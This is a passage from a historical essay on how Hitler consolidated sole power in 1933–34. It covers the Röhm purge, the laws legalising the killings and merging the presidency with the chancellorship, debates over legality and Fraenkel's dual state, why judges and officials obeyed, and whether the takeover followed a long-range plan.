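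Longerich and Krausnick disagree about how firmly Hitler controlled the killings. Krausnick says the operation had become impossible to oversee by 2 July, and that lower-ranking men in Silesia were murdering people on their own initiative. Longerich replies that 76 of the 90 murders took place in Munich, Berlin and Silesia, where the leadership had intended to strike, and that arbitrary killing was part of the purpose. This concentration shows that Hitler could stop the murders from spreading, but not that he chose each victim, a question Longerich considers irrelevant. Germans had to guess who had been shot and why, which made them more afraid.

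### The law of 3 July

On 3 July the cabinet passed a law with a single operative sentence, which declared that the measures taken from 30 June to 2 July to suppress treasonous attacks were lawful as self-defence of the state. The law named no victims and provided for no investigation.

Gürtner, the minister of justice, supported the law. Lutz Schwerin von Krosigk, the finance minister, later defended Gürtner's reasoning that without it, any criminal could have claimed to be acting for the good of the state. By legalising only the measures against treason, the argument ran, the cabinet would leave other murders open to prosecution. But Hitler stopped proceedings that prosecutors in Silesia had opened over killings nobody in Berlin had ordered, and Gürtner helped him.

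On 12 July, with Himmler and Heydrich beside him, Göring told senior prosecutors that the killings had been lawful even before the cabinet passed its law, that no authority had a right to review them, and that the law and the Führer's will were one. Gürtner thanked him for the speech. The next day Hitler told the Reichstag that in those hours he had been the German people's supreme judge.

Carl Schmitt, one of Germany's best-known constitutional lawyers, turned this claim into a legal theory. He had represented the national government in court in 1932 after Papen removed the Prussian ministers. In his article *Der Führer schützt das Recht* ("The Führer Protects the Law"), published on 1 August 1934, he argued that a true leader is always also a judge, and that in a moment of extreme danger the leader creates law directly by acting. In his view, the killings were therefore a form of justice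 in themselves and did not need a later statute to excuse them.

Gürtner's position made the killings lawful because of the statute, so any further killings would need another statute, whereas Schmitt's theory required only Hitler's decision. Schmitt still allowed for the prosecution of people who had killed without Hitler's authority, but his theory gave courts no way to question Hitler himself. Schmitt had been close to Schleicher's circle before 1933, so he may also have been anxious to prove his loyalty.

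No one in a position to punish Hitler tried to. On 2 July a telegram in Hindenburg's name thanked Hitler for saving the German people from a serious danger, though it is unclear how much the sick president knew or whether he wrote it. Papen protested about his treatment and offered to resign, but before the end of July he agreed to become Hitler's envoy in Vienna. Blomberg defended the operation to his officers and foreign journalists, even though two of the dead were generals.

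Krausnick thinks the violence of the purge horrified many Germans, but that most were relieved to be rid of SA men who had terrorised their neighbourhoods and whose leaders had lived in luxury. Nazi propaganda also emphasised the homosexuality of Röhm and others, which Hitler had known about and tolerated for years.

The army believed it had won, and the SA never regained its political influence. But on 20 July Hitler made the SS independent of the SA and put it directly under himself. He also promised the SS an armed force the size of a division, although he had told the generals in February that the army alone would bear arms.

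### August 1934

At the end of July Hindenburg was dying. Under a constitutional amendment of December 1932, the president of the supreme court would have stood in for him until voters elected a successor. On 1 August the cabinet prevented this by passing a law that, on Hindenburg's death, would merge the offices of president and chancellor and transfer the president's powers to "the Führer and Reich Chancellor Adolf Hitler". The Enabling Act was supposed to protect those powers. Hindenburg died on the morning of 2 August.

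Hitler, who was still chancellor, now also held the power to dismiss the chancellor and became supreme commander of the armed forces. That same day, Blomberg had every soldier swear a new oath. The previous oath, introduced in December 1933, had bound soldiers to serve their people and fatherland. In the new one, they swore before God to obey Hitler, by name, unconditionally. According to the Holocaust Museum, the military leaders wrote the oath themselves. It became a legal requirement only on 20 August, when the cabinet passed a law that also made civil servants swear loyalty to Hitler.

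On 19 August the government asked voters to approve the merger. Hindenburg's son Oskar had told radio listeners the evening before that his father had seen Hitler as his successor. The official results were as follows:

| Result | Votes | Share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 38.4 million | 88.1% |
| No | 4.3 million | 9.9% |
| Invalid | 0.9 million | 2.0% |

Turnout in the August 1934 referendum was 95.7%, and 89.9% of valid ballots were yes votes, down from 95.1% in the referendum on leaving the League of Nations nine months earlier. Neither vote was free, as opposition parties were banned and many people feared that officials would find out how they had voted, so these figures cannot measure Hitler's support. But more than five million people refused to vote yes seven weeks after the killings, and the drop since November fits Longerich's evidence from police and administrative reports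 that discontent had grown in the first half of 1934.

The result did not affect who governed, since the merger had been in force for seventeen days. Historians end the consolidation here because Hitler no longer shared the leadership of the state with anyone. Longerich treats the murders as the start of Hitler's breakthrough to sole rule and the takeover of the presidency as its completion, and Bracher's last stage ends at the same point. The generals kept some independence in running the army until February 1938, when Hitler forced out Blomberg and Fritsch, but after August 1934 no officer could appeal to a president above Hitler.

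## Was the takeover legal, and did legality matter?

Hitler came to office lawfully, but by August 1934 his cabinet was breaking the Enabling Act, which had given it most of its power. The Nazis never repealed the Weimar constitution, so the fairest way to judge the legality of each step is against that constitution and, from March 1933, the Act that amended it.

| Step | Assessment | Main reason |
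|---|---|---|
| Hitler's appointment, 30 January 1933 | Lawful | Article 53 let the president choose the chancellor |
| Reichstag Fire Decree, 28 February 1933 | Doubtful | Article 48 allowed only temporary measures to restore order |
| Exclusion of the Communist deputies, March 1933 | Unlawful | Voters had elected them, and no law had yet cancelled their seats |
| The Reichsrat's assent to the Enabling Act, 23 March 1933 | Doubtful | The delegates answered to state governments that the Nazis had taken over by force |
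| Abolition of the Reichsrat, 14 February 1934 | Unlawful | Article 2 of the Enabling Act protected it |
| Law on the killings, 3 July 1934 | Doubtful | The cabinet could make laws, but this one excused murder after the fact |
| Merger of the presidency and chancellorship, 1 August 1934 | Unlawful | Article 2 protected the president's powers |

### The steps in dispute

In *The Dual State*, Fraenkel (1941) accepted that Hitler's appointment as chancellor was constitutional. Fraenkel was a Jewish lawyer who could practise in Berlin until 1938 because he had served in the First World War, and he wrote the first version of the book there in secret. Strenge (2020), in the legal study *30. Januar 1933 bis 2. August 1934*, is less sure, and asks whether a president could choose a chancellor without regard to parliament and whether he could choose an enemy of the constitution.

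The first doubt applies equally to Brüning, Papen and Schleicher. Hindenburg himself had raised something like the second in August 1932, when he refused to give Hitler full power. He said his conscience would not let him hand it to a movement that meant to use it one-sidedly. On the evening of 30 January 1933, the *Vossische Zeitung*, a Berlin newspaper, asked what had changed his mind. But no article of the constitution barred its enemies from the chancellorship, so these doubts are better reasons for thinking the appointment wrong than illegal.

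The fire decree is harder to judge. Fraenkel held that emergency rule is compatible with a constitution on three conditions: the legal order must really be in danger, the government must intend to restore it as soon as possible, and the emergency must end once order is restored. He believed the Nazis had created the danger themselves, which is doubtful if van der Lubbe acted alone. They clearly failed to meet the other two conditions. Fraenkel therefore considered the coup to be the Nazis' use of the decree, not the fire or Hindenburg's signature.

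Herlinde Pauer-Studer, a philosopher who has written a book on Nazi legal theory, points out in the journal JUSTICE that no legal body could decide whether the president was acting within the constitution. Weimar courts had also refused to examine whether an emergency made martial law necessary. Fraenkel contrasts them with judges in a case under English law, who claimed the power and the duty to decide whether a state of war existed.

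The ministers knew what they would gain by leaving out the Communist deputies. According to the cabinet minutes of 15 March, which Schneider quotes, Frick worked out the quorum both with and without them. Göring added that, if necessary, they could get their majority by ordering some Social Democrats out of the chamber. Meissner, head of the president's office, warned that the bill might still run into trouble in the Reichsrat, but Hitler said he was confident of overcoming it. The Nazis were taking over the last independent state governments that same week.

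Evans argues in *The Coming of the Third Reich* that Göring acted illegally when he refused to count the Communists, and that the Reichsrat's assent to the Enabling Act was irregular because the states no longer had properly constituted governments. The second fault is more serious. The Act met the Reichstag's requirements even with the Communists counted, but as a constitutional amendment it also needed two-thirds of the Reichsrat. Prussia's legal position there was especially weak, because Hindenburg's decree of 6 February had overridden the constitutional court's ruling in favour of the ousted ministers. If the Reichsrat's assent was invalid, so were the Enabling Act and every law the cabinet based on it.

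The 1934 measures arguably had a legal basis apart from the Enabling Act. The law of 30 January 1934 let the cabinet make new constitutional law, and it did not repeat the limits in Article 2 of the Enabling Act. But this defence depends on accepting the election that produced the Reichstag that passed the law. That election had a single list and took place after the cabinet had used the Enabling Act to outlaw every party except the Nazis.

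The killings of June 1934 were legally murder when the SS committed them. The law that excused them is harder to classify, because the Enabling Act let the cabinet depart from the constitution and did not plainly rule out a retroactive pardon. Strenge lists it among the retroactive laws made for a single case. Such a law only approves past acts and gives nobody a rule to follow. Fraenkel thought the pardon changed nothing, since Hitler could by then have acted in the same way without it.

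### A revolution and a legal one

Pauer-Studer explains that Nazi jurists needed a radical political break with the Republic but also had to defend the new government's measures as legally valid. Ernst Rudolf Huber, a student of Carl Schmitt who became professor of constitutional law at Kiel, tried to do both. In 1939 he wrote that the Weimar constitution had ended with Hitler's appointment, and that the Nazi state rested on new foundations, chiefly the Enabling Act and the law of 30 January 1934. His argument was inconsistent, because both had become law through Article 76, the amendment provision of the constitution that he said had already ended.

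Huber resolved this by separating legality from legitimacy. In his view, the Nazis' laws were legal because the Nazis had followed Weimar procedures for the sake of public order, but they were legitimate, and so binding, because they agreed with the principles of the Nazi movement. This distinction allowed him to set legality aside whenever it was an obstacle. He criticised the supreme court for observing in October 1934 that the fire decree applied only "until further notice", even though the court was repeating the decree's own words.

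Other Nazi theorists argued that Hitler had merely continued the Weimar practice of governing by decree. Pauer-Studer answers that earlier governments had used Article 48 to save democracy, while the Nazis used it to destroy democracy. That is a fair description of Brüning's government but too generous to Papen's, which had used the article against the Prussian government. Papen's abuse of Article 48 gave the Nazis a precedent, but it did not make their own use of the article lawful.

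Many later writers treat the legality as a façade. Strenge says that what happened was legal only in appearance, and insists that "pseudo-legal" just means illegal. Waldhoff, in *Verfassungsgeschichte*, lecture slides on constitutional history, speaks of a cloak of legality at home. By contrast, German History in Documents and Images' *Ermächtigungsgesetz (23. März 1933)* says Hitler decided to extend his dictatorship by largely legal means. *Apostates of the Rechtsstaat*, a thesis from Emory University, criticizes post-war scholars for concentrating on violence outside the law and overlooking how much Nazi jurists took from Weimar law.

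The two sides agree on most of the facts. The government published its decrees, collected the signatures and held the votes, but it also broke the rules at several points. The façade reading is the better judgment of whether the takeover was lawful, because the later measures either depended on a defective Enabling Act or contradicted it. But the word "façade" understates the laws' practical effect. *Law against the Rule of Law* (Ermakoff, 2020) describes how the Nazis used them to weaken opponents, hollow out institutional checks and restrict civil freedoms.

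### The dual state

Fraenkel argued that two kinds of rule existed side by side. In what he called the normative state, courts and officials applied statutes, both old and new Nazi ones. In the prerogative state, the secret police and other political authorities took whatever measures they thought the situation required, unrestrained by law.

The normative state covered a great deal of daily life. Karl Loewenstein, a Munich jurist who had moved to Yale, surveyed it at the start of 1936 in *Law in the Third Reich*. The Nazis had promised since 1920 to replace "Roman" law with German law, but he found the old codes of civil and commercial law still in force, so a businessman could still go to court over an unpaid bill. The only practical result of the campaign against Roman law was that universities stopped examining students in it.

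He could do so only as long as the authorities did not consider the matter political, and they decided what was political. In one case, dismissed employees were claiming severance pay from an association that the Nazis had taken over. According to an article in JUSTICE, a lawyer for the Gestapo told the court that the Gestapo could do anything it considered necessary and that its actions would have legal effect. Fraenkel, who was arguing the other side, asked whether the Gestapo could even dissolve a marriage.

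At first some courts tried to limit the prerogative state. In January 1935 the highest administrative court in Prussia ruled that the fire decree had not extended the basic scope of police powers. But that May another senior Prussian court, the Kammergericht, held that the decree removed every legal restraint on the police that stood in the way of the decree's aims. It also held that nobody could appeal on the ground that a measure was unnecessary.

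The decree's preamble was still an obstacle because it named only Communist violence. The Kammergericht avoided this limit with a theory of indirect Communist danger. It held that members of a Catholic youth group had broken the law by hiking and playing sports together, because displays of religious difference divided the nation and so helped the Communists. In 1936 the supreme court used the same theory against opponents of vaccination. In September of that year an administrative court in Württemberg dropped the pretence of a Communist threat and said that the decree covered any threat to public order. In Baden, a court upheld a police ban on a Protestant nursing association because it competed with the local Red Cross, which the Nazis ran.

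Both states dealt with Martin Niemöller, a Protestant pastor. In March 1938 a special court for political cases, with hand-picked judges, tried him fairly and fined him 2,000 marks. The Gestapo, which had wanted a long prison sentence, kept him in custody and sent him to a concentration camp, where he remained until the end of the war. Hans Petter Graver, a law professor in Oslo, tells the story in Verfassungsblog's *Judges Under Stress and the Duty to Resist* (2025).

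Fraenkel called the fire decree the constitutional charter of the Third Reich. Raithel and Strenge (2000), in *Die Reichstagsbrandverordnung*, think such labels give the Enabling Act too little weight. Fraenkel's own distinction between the prerogative state and the normative state suggests that both measures were important. The decree was the basis of the prerogative state, while the Act let the cabinet rewrite the statutes that the normative state applied.

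### What legal form did for Hitler

Fraenkel thought the Nazis benefited from pretending to respect the law mainly in the early period, when they could not fully rely on the army and the officials. He judged that on 28 February 1933 the SA's fighting power was negligible compared with that of the police and the army. Hitler needed those forces to obey him or at least not interfere, and most of their members had not joined to serve the Nazis.

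The takeover's legal form gave officials a reason to keep working. A policeman who arrested a Communist on 1 March 1933 was enforcing a decree that Hindenburg had signed, just as he had enforced Hindenburg's decrees under Brüning and Papen. He did not have to believe in Hitler to go on doing his job, but he would have needed a reason to stop.

Legality also put anyone who resisted in the wrong. Once Frick had appointed Epp in Bavaria, the fire decree obliged state officials to obey. A police commander who defended Held's government against Epp would have been committing an offence, even though the SA had caused the disorder.

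Respect for the law could lead both deputies and soldiers to comply with Hitler. He had threatened to go ahead without the Enabling Act if the Centre Party refused it, so voting for the Act could seem like a way to keep the government within the law. After 20 August 1934, a soldier who refused to swear the oath to Hitler was breaking the law.

German judges made the new regime seem more legitimate by staying in office. Graver argues in *Why Adolf Hitler Spared the Judges* that judges who continue to serve lend validity to a new regime even when it has taken power illegally. German judges never made a protest like that of Norway's supreme court judges, who resigned in December 1940 over the German occupiers' claims and so sent Norwegians a clear message that the new rulers were illegitimate.

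### Was terror enough to make people obey?

The alternative explanation is that people obeyed out of fear. *The Nature of the Third Reich* stresses that intimidation was everywhere and that the public knew about the concentration camps. Fear explains well why opponents and bystanders kept silent, but it explains less well why policemen, clerks and judges carried out the government's orders, because a regime needs willing people to carry out its terror.

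Judges are the best test, since they risked comparatively little. Graver finds that the regime secured their compliance largely without disciplining them or interfering in the courts. He quotes Loewenstein, who wrote in 1948 that no judge was reported to have been sent to a camp, or even to have lost a pension, for resigning. Very few judges opposed the regime openly, and some of those who did faced nothing worse than a transfer, a missed promotion or removal on a pension.

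Lothar Kreyssig, a judge in Chemnitz, drafted a letter of resignation in the spring of 1933, then decided that leaving would be too easy. Soon afterwards the authorities detained the Jews of the town and assigned him their cases. He put his other work aside, found every complaint groundless and released all the prisoners. An article in JUSTICE repeats the view that he was the only judge who refused to serve the regime from the bench. Graver has collected other examples, but agrees that most judges were loyal.

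Fear still played some part. In April 1933 SA men forced their way into courthouses across Germany and drove out Jewish judges and lawyers, while most of their colleagues stood by. Graver considers this a decisive moment, though he thinks shame and guilt broke the judges' resistance, which is hard to prove. Loewenstein's evidence also relies on hindsight, since a judge who watched the SA assault a colleague in 1933 could not have known that his own pension was safe. And not every jurist was safe. Martin Gauger, a prosecutor who refused to swear the oath to Hitler, later died in custody.

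Many officials also agreed with the government. Strenge finds broad approval of Nazi ideas in the civil service before 1933. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum describes senior judges as conservative nationalists who believed in strengthening the government's authority but also wanted its actions to have a legal basis. A statute may have removed the last scruple such men had about measures they already half approved of. The evidence does not show how much of their obedience came from the statute and how much from approval.

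After the war, the legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch offered a more flattering explanation. He blamed positivism, the belief that "law is law", for leaving judges defenceless against criminal laws, as Morris recounts in *Accommodating Nazi Tyranny*. The rulings on the fire decree are evidence against this explanation. Read literally, the decree covered only Communist violence, so judges had to ignore its text to apply it to hikers and nurses.

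Jurists who insisted on the rules caused the Nazis trouble. The acquittals in the Reichstag fire case spoiled what Hitler and Göring had expected to be a show trial. Prosecutors in Munich began investigating killings at Dachau in May 1933, and courts convicted guards from several camps of mistreating prisoners, until Hitler put a stop to such convictions with pardons in 1935. He had tolerated them for two years, which suggests he thought the courts' cooperation was worth the trouble.

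Hitler may have been able to complete the takeover without legal form. Fraenkel, who had more reason than most to value legal safeguards, thought the Nazis would probably have succeeded even if German courts had been able to review emergency rule. Legal form probably mattered most in February and March 1933, when the police and the army could still have crushed the SA. By the summer of 1934, Hitler could have his rivals shot and have the cabinet legalize the killings afterwards.

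## Did the takeover need an eighteen-month plan?

Hitler took eighteen months to go from chancellor to sole ruler. The takeover could have lasted that long without anyone planning it that far ahead, and its length depends on which dates a historian picks.

### Choosing the dates

By day 52 Hitler's cabinet could make laws without parliament or the president, and by day 165 the Nazi Party had no legal rivals. Ziemann and Rossol regard the Nazi revolution as complete at that point. The historian Christopher Browning, quoted in the Understanding Society blog essay *Trump, Hitler, and the politics of legality*, likewise says it took five months to establish a one-party dictatorship and police state.

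Counting up to the merger of the presidency and chancellorship adds another 384 days, or 70% of the total. The timing of the merger depended on Hindenburg's health. If he had died in October 1933, the takeover might have been nine months shorter without any better planning, though Hitler would have had to win over the generals before he had settled with the SA. The end date could also be later. *Working Towards the Führer*, Kershaw's 1993 article, argues that Hitler was free of every institutional restraint only by 1938, after the removal of Blomberg and Fritsch.

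The starting point makes an even bigger difference:

| Starting point | To the Enabling Act | To the one-party law | To the merger of offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitler enters politics, 1919 | About 13½ years | About 14 years | About 15 years |
| Munich putsch, November 1923 | 9 years 4 months | 9 years 8 months | 10 years 9 months |
| Hitler's testimony in Leipzig, September 1930 | 2 years 6 months | 2 years 10 months | 3 years 10 months |
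| Papen becomes chancellor, June 1932 | 10 months | 13 months | 26 months |
| Hitler becomes chancellor, January 1933 | 52 days | 165 days | 549 days |

Beck and Jones argue that the seizure of power ran at least from Papen's appointment to the killings of June 1934. That period includes the removal of the Prussian government, which helped Hitler greatly, but Papen did that for his own purposes. Volker Ullrich, in an essay in *Deutschland 1933* (Weber, Ullrich and colleagues, 2023), finds no straight path from 1923 to 1933. In that time Hitler gave up on armed revolt, turned to elections and twice refused to join a government on Hindenburg's terms. The longer periods show how persistent he was, but they give little evidence of how far ahead he planned.

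### Signs of a plan

When Hitler testified in Leipzig in 1930, he said the Nazis would use legal means and then mould the state into the form they considered necessary, according to Time's *Germany*. Germans came to call this his "oath of legality". A news cable from the trial, Papers Past's *Heads Will Roll Off*, reports that he predicted victory after "another couple of elections". Two national elections did follow before he took office, but the Nazis lost votes in the second, and he became chancellor through a bargain with the men around Hindenburg. He also had reasons to promise legality whatever he intended. German History in Documents and Images' *Hitler on the Witness Stand at the Reich Court in Leipzig* describes the testimony as a chance for publicity, which he used to present his party as law-abiding and respectful of the army's independence.

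Hitler's speech to the military commanders on 3 February 1933 is better evidence, because he gave it in private and already held office. General Liebmann, who was there, took the notes published in German History in Documents and Images as *Hitler's Comments at a Dinner with the Chiefs of the Army*. Hitler wanted to remove the "cancer of Democracy", destroy Marxism, break anyone who would not be converted and bring back conscription. He told the commanders it was impossible to say yet how Germany should use its regained strength, though conquest in the east would probably be better than fighting for export markets.

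He also told the commanders that he did not intend an Italian-style merger of the army and the SA, nearly seventeen months before he had Röhm killed over much the same issue. But the generals wanted to hear this, and Hitler then let Röhm expand the SA into a force of millions, which he would hardly have done if he had already decided to break it. Liebmann's notes contain no timetable for ending democracy, but they condense a speech of two and a half hours, so Liebmann may have left things out.

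Hitler did look several weeks ahead when he insisted on an election. Ritthaler (1960), in *Eine Etappe auf Hitlers Weg zur ungeteilten Macht*, says that Hitler wanted an enabling act from the start, and Ziemann and Rossol say that he was certain of winning a majority. Ritthaler thinks that if the Nazis had won a majority, Hitler would soon have disregarded his promise to keep the cabinet unchanged. They fell short, so he bargained with the Centre Party for the Act instead, which suggests that his objective was firm but he was flexible about how to reach it.

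The judges at Nuremberg saw a more deliberate sequence. According to the extract of their judgment published by PHDN, a French history website, the cabinet lacked the votes for the Enabling Act, so it used the fire decree to detain Communist deputies and then introduced the bill. The prosecutors had charged the defendants with a common plan, so the court had to look for one. But the arrests began a week before the election, when nobody knew how many votes Hitler would be short, and the bill would have passed even with every Communist present.

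### The rehearsal in Thuringia

Hitler's party had already tried many of its 1933 methods in Thuringia, a small state in central Germany. *Generalprobe in Thüringen* (Ullrich, 2024) calls this a dress rehearsal. In the state election of December 1929, the Nazis won only 11.3% of the vote and six seats. But the parties of the centre and right had 23 seats to the left's 24 and refused to govern with the Social Democrats, so they needed the Nazis for a majority. Hitler demanded the interior and education ministries for Wilhelm Frick and gave the other parties three days to accept or face a new election.

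Hitler explained in a letter of 2 February 1930 why he wanted those posts. The interior minister controlled the police and the appointment and dismissal of all officials, and the education minister controlled the schools, the university and the theatres. Anyone who held both posts and used them ruthlessly, he wrote, could achieve extraordinary things. That March, Frick got a state enabling law through parliament by 28 votes to 25. The law largely freed the government from parliamentary control for six months. He dismissed officials loyal to the Republic and put his own men in charge of the police in Weimar and Gera.

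Frick held office for fourteen months. The national government twice withheld police funding, and the constitutional court struck down three of the nationalist prayers he had introduced in schools. He finally lost his post because Fritz Sauckel, the regional Nazi leader, called the politicians of the German People's Party, a coalition partner, doddering old men and traitors. Hitler travelled to Weimar to placate them but failed, and on 1 April 1931 they joined the left in a vote of no confidence.

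In January 1933, Hitler again had the threat of an election and an enabling act in mind, and again wanted the police. A Berlin correspondent quoted in the Hawera Star's *New Cabinet of Germany* (1933) reported that Hitler at first refused the chancellorship because Papen would control the Prussian police. Menzel's study of how Hitler obtained German citizenship in Brunswick describes that state, where the Nazis joined a coalition in 1930, as another model for Berlin. So by 1933 the Nazis knew which offices mattered and how to use them, but this did not amount to a schedule.

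### Signs of improvisation

One detailed written plan survives, but it was for a different kind of takeover. In September 1931 leading Nazis in Hesse drew up instructions for seizing power after a Communist uprising. Hitler disowned the plan, saying in JTA's *Hitler Repudiates Starving Out Jews Plan and Conscript Labour State* that the party could not answer for a few members out of 800,000 who did "something idiotic". Schmid notes that the public prosecutor declined to act because the plan supposedly applied only if the Communists rose first. The Nazis therefore had good reason to think, well before the Reichstag fire, that a Communist threat would excuse extreme measures.

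Party leaders also spoke of force as a fallback. According to JTA's *Jewish State Official Appears for Prussian Government Against Hitler Before Supreme Court*, a Prussian official testified in 1932 that Goebbels, Frick and Röhm had publicly called Hitler's candidacy for president the last attempt to win power legally, and had said the SA would take power by force if it failed. Hitler lost to Hindenburg that April, and the SA did not rise. Either the threat was a bluff or the leaders decided against it.

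Several of the steps taken in 1933 were responses to events. Gedenkort Papestraße's *Takeover of power by the National Socialists* explains that Hindenburg signed the decree of 4 February after the Communists had called for a general strike. If van der Lubbe acted alone, the Nazis could not have planned for the Reichstag fire. Schmid says that Hitler and Goebbels saw that night how useful the fire was, whoever had set it. Ziemann and Rossol judge that the Nazis followed no blueprint and used whatever opportunities they found or could create.

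Local SA men often acted before their leaders. Ziemann and Rossol argue that their violence forced the takeover of the states and towns, and that the leadership called the boycott of 1 April to channel pressure from below. But the leadership also took the initiative in Bavaria, where Hitler was discussing the next steps with Röhm and Wagner while Held still hoped for a coalition.

Historians disagree about when Hitler turned against Röhm. Kershaw says Hitler agreed to the purge late and reluctantly, after Himmler and Göring had prepared it with the army's support. Beck and Jones think Papen's speech at Marburg, thirteen days before the purge, forced him to act. Krausnick suspects Hitler delayed on purpose.

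The merger of the presidency and chancellorship was an old ambition carried out in a hurry. Bundesarchiv's *Ministerbesprechung vom 1. August 1934, 21.30 Uhr*, the minutes of that evening's cabinet meeting, begin with Hitler reporting that the doctors gave Hindenburg at most 24 hours to live. Frick presented the bill and the cabinet approved it. Göring then insisted, over Frick's objection, that every minister sign the law. Hitler said he wanted the voters to confirm it, and Frick thought a referendum might be possible as early as 19 August. Blomberg announced that he would have the soldiers swear loyalty to Hitler as soon as Hindenburg died. An earlier draft of the law existed, but the ministers apparently first saw the final text at the meeting.

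### Intention, rivalry and "working towards the Führer"

This evidence is part of a larger dispute about Nazi Germany. Intentionalists explain events mainly by Hitler's aims. Structuralists, also called functionalists, put more weight on institutions, competition between Nazi leaders and pressure from the movement. Beck and Jones place Bracher among the intentionalists and Mommsen among their critics. Mommsen feared that a history centred on Hitler would excuse everyone else, especially the conservatives who helped him into office.

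Bracher and Turner were closer on January 1933 than these labels suggest. Bracher held the circle around Hindenburg responsible for Hitler's appointment, and argued that political paralysis had given a few individuals unusual influence. Turner went further and thought Schleicher could still have prevented the appointment after Papen met Hitler secretly on 4 January. Other historians doubted that individual decisions mattered so much. George Mosse believed that Hitler, or something like Hitlerism, would probably have come to power even without the Depression.

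Kershaw's "Working Towards the Führer" combines Hitler's aims and the initiative of others in one explanation. The title comes from a speech that Werner Willikens, a senior official in the food ministry, gave on 21 February 1934. Willikens said that Hitler could hardly order from above everything he meant to achieve, so everyone had a duty to "work towards the Führer" along the lines he would wish, instead of waiting for instructions. Those who got it right would one day be rewarded with the "sudden legal confirmation" of their work.

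In Kershaw's account, Hitler's vague promise of national rebirth united such people across groups that otherwise disagreed and spurred them to act. His authority gave them cover for measures that would previously have been unthinkable. Even people who were not believers could advance his aims, such as a businessman who questioned a competitor's "Aryan" ancestry to get rid of him. Hitler often stayed out of the details. A former adjutant recalled Hitler's view that many problems sorted themselves out if one did not interfere.

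Willikens's phrase about legal confirmation describes much of what happened in 1933. SA men drove officials out of town halls in March, and the Civil Service Law gave dismissals a legal basis in April. The football clubs that offered to remove Jews had received no order to do so. Kershaw's own example from 1933 is the July sterilisation law. The doctors' association had proposed a voluntary scheme shortly before Hitler took office, and the government quickly made sterilisation compulsory.

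The idea fits the bargain of January 1933 less well, because Papen and Hugenberg thought they were using Hitler for their own ends. Most of Kershaw's examples come from later years, when Hitler had stopped chairing regular cabinet meetings. But Kershaw's description of a regime with a distant vision and little coherent medium-term planning is close to what the documents from 1933 and 1934 show.

### How far ahead did anyone have to look?

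A goal is a result someone wants, while a plan is the sequence of actions meant to achieve it. Hitler had openly held the goal of ending democracy for years. Time reported in February 1933 that he opened his election campaign with a broadcast declaring that the parliamentary system "must be fought". The attack on the unions shows that a goal can exist long before a recorded plan. According to Schmid, Hitler promised a group of industrialists on 18 May 1932 that he would remove the unions. The first dated plan for doing so appears in Goebbels' diary eleven months later, fifteen days before the raids.

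A fixed goal can replace much of a plan, because it lets someone judge quickly whether an unexpected event is useful. But Hitler also turned down immediate gains to pursue larger ones. In August 1932 he refused the vice-chancellorship. On 30 January 1933 he passed up the quick majority that Hugenberg's proposed ban on the Communists would have brought, and insisted on an election, which came about five weeks later.

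The estimates below run from the first recorded preparation for each step to the step itself.

| Step | First recorded preparation | Lookahead | Feedback before later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment, 30 January 1933 | Hitler and Papen meet on 4 January | 26 days | Hindenburg agrees to dissolve the Reichstag |
| Fire decree, 28 February | Frick drafts it overnight | Under a day | The conservative ministers and Hindenburg approve it |
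| Election, 5 March | Hitler demands it in late January | About 5 weeks | The Nazis fall short of a majority |
| Takeover of Bavaria, 9 March | Talks in Berlin after the election | Up to 4 days | The army in Munich stays out |
| Enabling Act, 23 March | Hitler raises it in cabinet on 7 March, having wanted it from the start | 16 to 52 days | Only the Social Democrats vote against it |
| Seizure of the unions, 2 May | Goebbels records the plan on 17 April | 15 days | No general strike follows |
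| One-party law, 14 July | Frick bans the Social Democrats on 22 June | 22 days | The other parties have already dissolved |
| Killings of 30 June 1934 | Röhm's rivals begin preparing in April | 2 to 3 months | The army and Hindenburg's telegram approve |
| Merger of offices, 1 August 1934 | Hitler and Blomberg want it by April | About 4 months | Soldiers swear the oath to Hitler |

On these figures, nobody had to plan more than about four months ahead, and most of the steps in 1933 needed only a few weeks. Some of the figures are probably too low, because people discuss plans before anyone writes them down and the Nazis destroyed many records of the 1934 killings. If Ritthaler is right, the lookahead for the Enabling Act was closer to 52 days than 16. But even doubling every estimate would leave the longest at about eight months.

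Feedback mattered as much as planning. When the army did nothing about Bavaria, Hitler learned that it would probably tolerate more, and he could have slowed down if it had objected. Someone moving step by step could wait for such reactions instead of having to predict them all in a plan made in January 1933.

### Other leaders who took over from inside

Benito Mussolini needed much longer than Hitler. King Victor Emmanuel III made him prime minister of Italy in October 1922, at the head of a coalition, while Fascist squads marched on Rome. A 1923 law gave the leading list two-thirds of the seats if it won at least a quarter of the vote. In June 1924 Fascists murdered Giacomo Matteotti, a Socialist deputy, and the scandal nearly brought Mussolini down. The opposition walked out of parliament, but the king did not dismiss Mussolini. In January 1925 Mussolini took responsibility for the violence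 and moved to open dictatorship. He outlawed the other parties in November 1926, four years after taking office. The king kept the power to dismiss him and used it in 1943.

Austrian Chancellor Engelbert Dollfuss got his chance to rule without parliament by accident. On 4 March 1933, all three of parliament's presiding officers resigned during a dispute over a vote, leaving nobody to chair the session. Dollfuss declared that parliament had eliminated itself, used police to stop it from meeting again, and governed under an economic emergency law from 1917. He crushed a Social Democratic uprising in February 1934 and introduced an authoritarian constitution that May, fourteen months after the resignations.

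Viktor Orbán's Hungary is a slower and milder case. His party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010 and used that majority to adopt a new constitution, change the election rules and gain influence over the courts and the media. Opposition parties stayed legal and kept contesting elections. Browning treats this "illiberal democracy" as a different model from Hitler's seizure of power.

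Dollfuss and Mussolini both exploited events they had not foreseen, as Hitler did after the Reichstag fire. But the cases are not independent. The Nazis had watched Mussolini for a decade, and Hitler referred to Italy when he told the generals what he would do differently.

### Why one success is a weak benchmark

People study Hitler's takeover because it worked, and success tends to make the steps look more deliberate and more certain than they were. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the nine steps in the table had an independent 80% chance of success. The sequence would succeed only 13% of the time, with six or seven failures for every takeover that historians remember. The actual steps were not independent, since each success made the next one easier, but the early ones could easily have failed.

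The same people failed at other times. Hitler's putsch collapsed in 1923, and Frick lost office in Thuringia after using several of the methods that later worked in Berlin. Papen and Schleicher had each expected to tame the Nazis, so some of the men with the clearest plans lost. More recently, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on 3 December 2024, but parliament voted it down within hours and he later lost the presidency.

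One case is enough to show that a takeover can succeed without an eighteen-month plan, but not how often attempts without long-range plans succeed or whether longer planning would have improved their chances. Answering those questions would require a list of attempts that includes the failures, many of which ended too early for anyone to recognise them as attempts.

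## Where could the takeover have been stopped?

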